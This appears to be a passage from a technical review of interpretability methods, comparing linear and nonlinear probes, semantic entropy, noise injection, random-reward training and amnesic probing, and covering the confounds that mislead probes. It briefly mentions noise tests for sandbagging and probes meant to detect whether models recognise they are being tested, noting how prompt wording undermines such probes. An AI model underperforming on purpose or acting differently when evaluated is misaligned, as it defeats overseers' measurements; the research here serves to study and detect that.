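The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores used no labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts, so the probe can't have memorised the answers. It could still have learned what right answers to such questions generally look like. A fairer comparison would give the output-based scores labelled examples too, for instance in the prompt that asks the model to judge an answer. The paper defines hidden knowledge as a gap between the probe and the best possible output-based score, but it tests only three such scores, and a better one would make the measured gap smaller.

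The probe may also have picked some of the never-sampled answers simply because it learned to recognise names that look like database entries. In training, every right answer matched the name in the database exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled from the model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. In the test, the added true answer was the only candidate taken from the database. Including the correct answers to other questions among the candidates, such as the real spouses of other people, would show how much this matters.

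Other work suggests that labels aren't the whole explanation. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on hidden states to estimate economic statistics, using only a few dozen labelled examples. These estimates were often more accurate than the language models' text answers, especially for less common statistics. A version that learned from other statistics, with no labels for the one it was estimating, also beat the text answers. This result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons step by step before answering.

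The size of a probe's lead also depends on which output-based score it is compared with. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, then scored each new answer by how far its hidden state lay in that direction. In five models, choosing answers by this score was correct more often than choosing by the model's own probabilities, by up to 32 percentage points on school science and general knowledge. A linear probe trained on the same 50 questions did about equally well.

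The lead was largest on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. With 50 labelled questions, the direction picked the right answer 72–81% of the time, compared with 29–40% for the models' probabilities. The models may know more than their answers show, or the labelled examples may simply have produced a direction that favours answers contradicting a popular belief. A direction found with school science questions didn't carry over to TruthfulQA, so it wasn't a general sign of truth.

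Armstrong and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the models' outputs use. But they mainly compared against the probability of generating each answer. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, asking the model to judge the answers always worked better than using generation probabilities, so outperforming those probabilities alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

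Two other studies measured how much hidden states add when a researcher already has other information:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden states with signals from the output of a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060. When the task was to tell whether an identifier existed in a database, they raised it by only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the other signals already had an AUROC close to 1.
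- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with features of the prompt, such as the category of the question. The hidden states added about 3 percentage points or less to the accuracy of predicting whether an answer was right, which was within the variation between test runs.

### Can another model's hidden states do as well?

If a probe reads what a model knows, it should work better on that model's hidden states than on another model's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with three models of similar size (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). They trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using the hidden state at the end of the question. One probe used the target's own hidden states. The others used hidden states from the other two models or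 from an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search.

On three standard sets of factual questions, the target's own hidden states did not consistently give better predictions than the best alternative. Gemma's gave an AUROC about 0.02 higher, but Llama's and Qwen's were no better and sometimes slightly worse. On two sets of maths problems, no model's own hidden states gave better predictions than the best alternative.

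This could mean that the probes mostly detect how hard a question is, which any capable model might represent. Alternatively, a probe on Gemma's hidden states could predict Llama's success by detecting whether Gemma knew the answer, since the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions. To separate these explanations, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't.

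On these questions, the target's own hidden states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual data set, by 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from retrieving facts. There was no advantage in maths, where success may depend more on the structure of the problem than on what a particular model has memorised. Nonlinear probes gave similar results.

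The advantage is statistically reliable but very small. The reported figures imply that probes on the target's own hidden states had an AUROC, averaged over layers, of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, compared with roughly 0.75 or more on the full sets of factual questions. The test also disadvantages the peer models, because a peer that knows an answer the target gets wrong may mislead the probe. But this can happen only if the peer's hidden states reflect what the peer itself knows, so the result still suggests that some of the information is specific to each model.

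These findings don't directly contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues. Ashuach and colleagues' probes read only the question, before the model answers. A probe that detected only a question's difficulty would give every candidate answer the same score, so it couldn't rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW". But many studies use a single answer per question, and their probes could score well by detecting easy questions.

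### Do hidden states track truth or recall?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ACL language research conference in 2026) argues that a probe may also detect that a model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. Its example is Barack Obama, whose name often occurs near "Chicago". That association can help a model answer questions about Obama when the right answer is Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say falsely that he was born there.

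To separate different kinds of error, they blocked attention from the tokens that name the subject and measured how much the model's output changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if blocking changed the output more than it did for right answers on average, and "unassociated" otherwise. An unassociated error is closer to a blind guess about someone the model has little information on. They then trained probes to tell right answers from each kind of error. The table shows the AUROC:

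| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token, Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer, Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probe on last token, Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer, Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Both methods, like methods that check whether repeated samples agree, detected unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so a probe can do well on an ordinary test set by detecting when the model has nothing to recall. Associated errors were more common for famous subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with 1% for those with the fewest.

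The probes still detected associated errors better than the answer's probability did, by 0.17 to 0.20. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about truth that this probability lacks, although the probes again had the advantage of labelled examples. Cheang and colleagues consider the remaining signal far too weak for practical use.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes another explanation, that directions in hidden states track how much probability a model gives its own answers. A probe would then recover from one hidden state roughly what a researcher could learn by sampling. This is hard to reconcile with the 9% of questions where a probe ranked first an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples. Such an answer has almost no probability, so a probe that tracked only probability should rank it near the bottom.

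### Semantic entropy

The tests so far require knowing the right answers. Sampling can also measure a model's uncertainty without an answer key, because a model that knows the answer should give it consistently. But the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital of France is Paris" three times. The entropy of these strings is 1.57 bits, the same as if it had answered "Naples" four times, "Rome" three times and "Berlin" three times.

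Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar in 2023, deals with this in three steps:

1. The researcher samples several answers to the question, typically five to ten.
2. A language model trained to detect entailment compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. The researcher calculates the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

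The three ways of saying "Paris" form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. The three different cities form three groups, and their semantic entropy is still 1.57 bits.

Generating the extra answers takes more computation, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the model's most likely answer, drew ten more answers, and labelled the state "high" or "low" according to the semantic entropy of those ten. The labels therefore come from a stochastic test, but the trained probe needs no sampling. Training it also requires no answer key, because the labels describe the consistency of the model's answers rather than their correctness.

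Kossen and colleagues tested their semantic entropy probes on four sets of questions and several models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes could predict semantic entropy from the last token of the question, before the model had started its answer. On new tasks, they detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, but less well than methods that draw about ten samples. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to detect because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it.

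A linear probe for semantic entropy takes less compute than sampling, but it doesn't find knowledge that the samples miss. It also has the same main weakness. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, and a perfect probe would predict zero too.

Later tests show how much this matters:

- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) calculated semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat popular misconceptions with confidence. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on correctness. The test used five samples at a fairly low temperature, which leaves less variation to measure than the ten samples of Kossen and colleagues.
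- *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested whether Polish language models could tell known entities from invented ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, and a measure of how widely the activity in one forward pass was spread over neurons had 0.94 to 0.98. But when the task was to tell right answers from wrong ones, the order reversed. A model can process an entity as familiar and still be unsure of a particular fact about it, which repeated answers may reveal.

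Probes for uncertainty also need examples of uncertainty to learn from, and these become scarce as models get better at the available questions. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, addressed this by deliberately damaging a model, either switching off random parts of its attention layers or training it to forget easy science questions. They trained linear probes on the damaged model's hidden states and applied them to the original model. On difficult questions, these probes gave notably better calibrated probabilities than probes trained without the damage. The hidden states of a model that has artificially lost an answer must therefore at least partly resemble those of a model that never had it.

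### Training on random rewards

Another way to look for ability that a model doesn't express is to train it a little and see whether it improves. The usual objection is that training can teach the skill, just as a probe can learn the task from its labels. *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses random rewards, so it doesn't give the model such labels.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Here, a coin toss decides each reward. Since the coin toss R is independent of the answer and of everything before it, it carries no information about whether the answer is correct (C):

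I(R; C | problem, training history) = 0

If the model still gets better on average, the improvement can't come from rewards that favoured correct answers. By chance, some coin tosses may reinforce a useful habit that the model already had, such as working through a problem step by step. The researchers still measure the results against correct answers.

They applied the test to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. They compared random rewards with rewards for correct answers, and measured the average gain in percentage points after 500 training steps:

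| Version of the model | Starting accuracy | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training (34 billion tokens) | near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly after the start of mid-training | 13.5% | large | 26.8 |

Mid-training is a later stage that uses more carefully selected text. The model's accuracy at the end of pre-training barely indicated how much it could gain from correct rewards. A test that only sampled its answers would have made the model look nearly as weak as the early version.

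Random rewards gave much less stable results. The gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Some of the paper's results are for the best run, which exaggerates the effect. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers, which reintroduces some of the information that the random rewards left out.

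Two further experiments help to explain the gains. In one, the researchers took a model from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-training model had written the answers, the pre-training model gained 2.9 points on average and the mid-training model gained 13.7. The difference must therefore come from the models themselves, not from luck in which answers earned rewards.

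The other experiment replaced the problems with random tokens. A mid-training model that started at 20.5% still reached up to 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless problems and random rewards, so it probably became better at using skills it already had. It may simply have followed the requested format more reliably. *Probe with Participation Trophies* acknowledges that the gains could come from a superficial change of this kind, which would count as an ability but wouldn't establish knowledge.

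Like the noise tests for sandbagging, random-reward training is informative mainly when the score rises. The early model may have had the skill even though it didn't improve, since other training might have brought it out. The method also takes far more compute than a linear probe, because each result requires several training runs. Its advantage is that the model has to produce the right answers itself, so there is no separate classifier that might have learned the task.

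## Which limits of linear and nonlinear probing does randomness leave in place?

A linear probe can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. Any probe, linear or not, can find information that the network never uses, or learn a quirk of its training data instead of the intended property. Whether randomness helps with these problems depends on what the researcher randomises, and stochastic probes take more compute than ordinary ones.

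### Information that no weighted sum can read

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and a researcher wants to know whether they are equal. A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c. Its scores for the equal pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two unequal pairs. It therefore can't score both equal pairs above both unequal ones. A quadratic probe can also use the product ab, which is 1 for equal pairs and −1 for unequal ones. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded two such numbers in 64-dimensional vectors. The linear probe was 50.1% accurate and the quadratic probe 100%.

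Drawing a linear probe's weights at random doesn't help it separate classes that need a curved boundary. If the weights are normally distributed, as in a Gaussian process probe, the weighted sum for any given state is also normally distributed. The average prediction is then above 0.5 exactly when the average sum is above zero, so the boundary is still flat. To find a curved boundary, a researcher still has to try a nonlinear probe, and control tasks and codelength can help them decide whether to trust it.

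The best-known dispute over linear and nonlinear probes concerns Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given only lists of moves, not the rules or the board, yet 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal. To test whether it tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, the error rates were 26.7% for linear probes and 25.4% for nonlinear ones.

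Li and colleagues then altered the hidden states until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network evidently used its information about the board and seemed to store it nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got linear probes to work by changing the labels from each disc's colour to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained on these labels were up to 99.6% accurate. With colour labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%. Colour poses the same problem as the equal numbers above, because a probe has to combine two facts to find it. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move.

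Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predicted moves by adding the "mine" direction to its hidden states. Judged against the altered board, the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the earlier nonlinear method and 2.72 with no intervention.

This finding came from a better guess about what the network represents. A distribution over linear weights would probably not have revealed it, and might have made "black" look like a fuzzy concept.

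### Days arranged in a circle

Some concepts take up more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

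A linear probe can still read the day of the week, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points on the circle from the other six. Two weighted sums are enough to locate a state on the circle. Engels and colleagues call such features linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense that each has a single direction. The Bayesian comparison of shapes by Kumar and colleagues can detect such an arrangement, but a curve that fits the observed states may still be meaningless between them.

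*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the gaps between weekdays on the circle in Llama-3.1-8B. If the circle were a continuous scale of time, the state for late on Monday should lie between those for Monday and Tuesday. Clock times shifted the states in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a state along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the states also clustered around the seven days, and the gaps were empty.

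Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small change to the state at layer 2 affects the state at layer 28. The effect was smallest near each of the seven days and larger between them. They calculated it from the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier one. A researcher could estimate the same quantity with random noise. If each number in the earlier state receives independent noise with a small standard deviation σ, the average squared change in the later state is about

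σ² × (sum of the squared entries of J)

Noise injection could reveal that the days of the week behave like seven separate states, which neither a linear probe nor a distribution over the probe's weights would show.

### Why linear probes often work

A linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum, is enough for many properties. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 language models in six languages. For inflection, such as tense and number, linear probes were generally 90–100% accurate at every layer, and nonlinear probes did about equally well. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached only 65–90%. The paper's results are inconsistent for a harder task, identifying a word's dictionary form. One passage reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate, and another reports that linear probes were more accurate by 20 to 50 points.

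Checking whether a subject and verb agree in number is different, because it again means testing whether two things are equal. Lee and Kondor trained probes for this on three small Pythia models. Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. Quadratic probes built around a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96, while unrestricted quadratic probes overfitted and reached only 0.82 to 0.87.

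*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a much larger gap. A linear probe predicted a model's final answer from its reasoning with 31.9% accuracy, and an attention probe did so with 88.0%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, so the one trained on real labels probably hadn't learned to solve the task on its own. But the two kinds of probe differ in more than linearity. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* explains, an attention probe combines the states of many tokens and learns how much weight to give each. It can pick out the few tokens that matter, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that any single hidden state stores the answer nonlinearly.

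Two theoretical papers try to explain why linear probes work so often. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) starts from the fact that a transformer's output layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the hidden state. It proves that any feature read in this way must lie in the same subspace in every context.

To test the idea, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%. The linear probe did succeed in some runs, where the network arranged the numbers in circles anyway. The proof covers only features that a linear layer can read, so it doesn't rule out features that only the nonlinear parts of the network use.

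Lee and Kondor begin with two models that always give identical outputs. Under standard conditions, the models' final hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A good family of probes should therefore be able to find the same properties in both. Among families with a limited number of adjustable weights that combine linearly, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this requirement, and linear probes are the simplest useful case.

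An invertible map can spread information from ten neurons over all 768 without changing what a linear probe can read. Which neurons seem to hold the information therefore depends on the network's coordinates, and trying more random masks doesn't remove that dependence.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe can read information that has no effect on the network's answer. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test for use by erasing the information:

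1. They train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's hidden states.
2. They remove the direction w that the probe found, replacing each state h with h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w. For h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), this gives (1, −1), whose weighted sum is zero.
3. They train a new probe on the altered states and repeat the process until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
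4. They feed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer and see how much its accuracy falls.

Removing many directions would damage any hidden state, so a control removes the same number of random directions. With no directions removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
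|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries fairly accurately, yet erasing that information did no harm. Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than erasing random directions. The test is not very informative about grammatical relations, because removing any 738 directions ruins the hidden state. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to importance, though six is too few to measure a correlation well. *Probing via Prompting* found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 by removing attention heads.

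The result for phrases also depends on the task. In the tests above, the word to be predicted was visible to BERT. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for erasing random directions, so that information may have contributed slightly to BERT's predictions.

Erasing can also change too much or remove too little. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that the repeated removal in steps 2 and 3 also makes random changes to the hidden states, and that mean projection and LEACE remove the target information more precisely. And since the procedure stops when linear probes can no longer predict the property, a nonlinear trace of it may survive.

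Randomizing a probe's weights can't show whether the network uses a property, because the probe's weights don't affect the network's answer. Control tasks, codelength and masks that hide neurons from the probe have the same limit. Injecting noise into the network does change its computation, so it can reveal dependence. But noise disturbs many properties at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them mattered. Amnesic probing combines probing with intervention. It uses a linear probe to choose what to erase, and it also erases random directions to measure how much damage any erasure would do.

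### When a probe learns the prompt

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, which may not be the intended property. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier truth probes failed on negated statements, possibly because they had learned features that correlated with truth in their training data. A more flexible probe can be more vulnerable to this. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a nonlinear probe's accuracy fell to about 54%, close to chance, on prompts containing decoy answers, while a linear probe's accuracy stayed well above chance.

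The wording of the prompts can affect a probe's results more than the model does. Researchers have used linear probes to study whether language models recognise that they are being tested. The probe's direction is the average hidden state on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Two research groups compared the scores of such probes with model size and found opposite trends.

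Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs and used the same task texts with each. Noël built a probe from each pair for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored every probe on the same 400 prompts.

Across 36 pairs of wordings, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and it was positive for 21 of them. The same wording for announcing a test gave +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on which wording represented ordinary use. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for each pair was largely the same on separate halves of the 400 prompts, and positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the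 scores.

Of the 400 prompts, the "test" prompts were multiple-choice questions and the others were real requests from users, so a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël helped show how much this mattered by taking the probes from one of the earlier studies and randomly swapping the two sides of each training pair, which made the probes' directions meaningless. These probes still reached 70–116% of the published scores.

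A distribution over the probe's weights would not reveal this problem. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, but from different halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.375, an angle of about 68°. A researcher who resampled the task texts a thousand times would get nearly identical probes and might conclude that the direction was certain.

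The posterior narrows as examples accumulate, but it doesn't account for how another researcher might have worded the prompts. Suppose every "test" prompt is multiple-choice, and the network represents the format but not whether it is being tested. With enough examples, the posterior narrows around one weight for the format, and the probe confidently labels a student's multiple-choice homework as a test of the model.

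A posterior can expose a confound if the network represents both the format (x₁) and the fact of being tested (x₂), and the two always match in training. The examples then determine w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂. For a new state with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the weighted sum is w₁ − w₂, so the probe gives a probability near 0.5 with wide uncertainty. But if the labels follow x₁ even slightly more closely than x₂, enough examples will make the posterior favor the format with little uncertainty.

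Randomness helps more when it varies the prompts. Noël estimates how reliably the scores rank the models with

reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, P measures how differently the models react to different wordings, I does the same for test items, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher uses k pairs of wordings and n sets of items. With one of each, the reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. An unlimited number of items would raise it to only 0.021, but an unlimited number of wordings would raise it to 0.541.

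Changing the task also weakens probes. Srey and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen-3-8B to detect wrong answers, then tested them on other data sets. Probes on the final hidden state averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on data sets of the same type, such as trivia and science questions, but 0.60 on different types, such as yes-or-no questions. A simpler summary that combined the variation between layers with output entropy reached 0.75 on different types.

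The nonlinear probe transferred worse than the linear one. With 128 labelled claims from biographies, the nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.74 on similar biographies, and the linear probe had 0.72. On eight other sets of claims, the nonlinear probe averaged 0.57 and the linear probe 0.61. The entropy of the model's output, which needs no labels, averaged 0.68 on those eight sets, although the ranking of the methods varied between models and topics.

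Noise injection and output sampling don't train on labels either, so they can't learn a confound from the labels. Their results still depend on the prompt, as the sandbagging test on Mistral Large showed.

### What each method costs

Running the language model usually takes far more computation than running the probe. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000. For 1,000 inputs and a probe that is ready to use, the costs are as follows:

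- A linear or nonlinear probe needs 1,000 forward passes, one for each input.
- Drawing 100 sets of weights needs no further passes, because the researcher can reuse the stored hidden states.
- Ten noise draws per input need 10,000 passes. Causal tracing needs many more, because each restored state requires its own pass. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 states to restore, which brings the total to 4.8 million.
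- Sampling 1,000 answers per input, as Gekhman and colleagues did, needs a million generations, each with one pass for every token of the answer.

Most uses of sampling need less computation than this. Semantic entropy with ten answers per input needs 10,000 generations for 1,000 inputs, and Srey and colleagues used five answers for the sampling methods in their comparison. Labels can cost more than computation, especially if experts have to write them, which gives an advantage to methods that need no training.

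| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Cost for 1,000 inputs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether a weighted sum predicts the property | Labels | 1,000 passes | Information that only a nonlinear function can read; whether the network uses what the probe finds |
| Nonlinear probe | Whether a more flexible function predicts the property | Labels and a check against memorising | 1,000 passes | Whether the network or the probe worked out the property; whether the network uses it |
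| Control task | How well a probe memorises random labels | Real and random labels | 1,000 passes | Whether the network uses the property |
| Codelength probe | How many bits the labels and the probe take to transmit | Labels and a prior | 1,000 passes | Whether the network uses the property; how certain any one prediction is |
| Gaussian process probe | A probability and the uncertainty about it | Labels, possibly only a few, and a prior | 1,000 passes for any number of weight draws | Nonlinear information; a confound that all the examples share |
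| Latent-variable probe | Which sets of neurons predict the property | Labels | 1,000 passes for any number of masks | Which neurons the network uses |
| Noise injection | How the output changes when noise disturbs the network | Access to the network's internals and usually the right answers | 10,000 passes with ten draws each | Which property the noise disrupted, unless there is a comparison |
| Output sampling | How often the model gives each answer | The model's outputs, plus the right answers to measure accuracy | 1,000,000 generations with 1,000 answers each | Knowledge that the model doesn't express |
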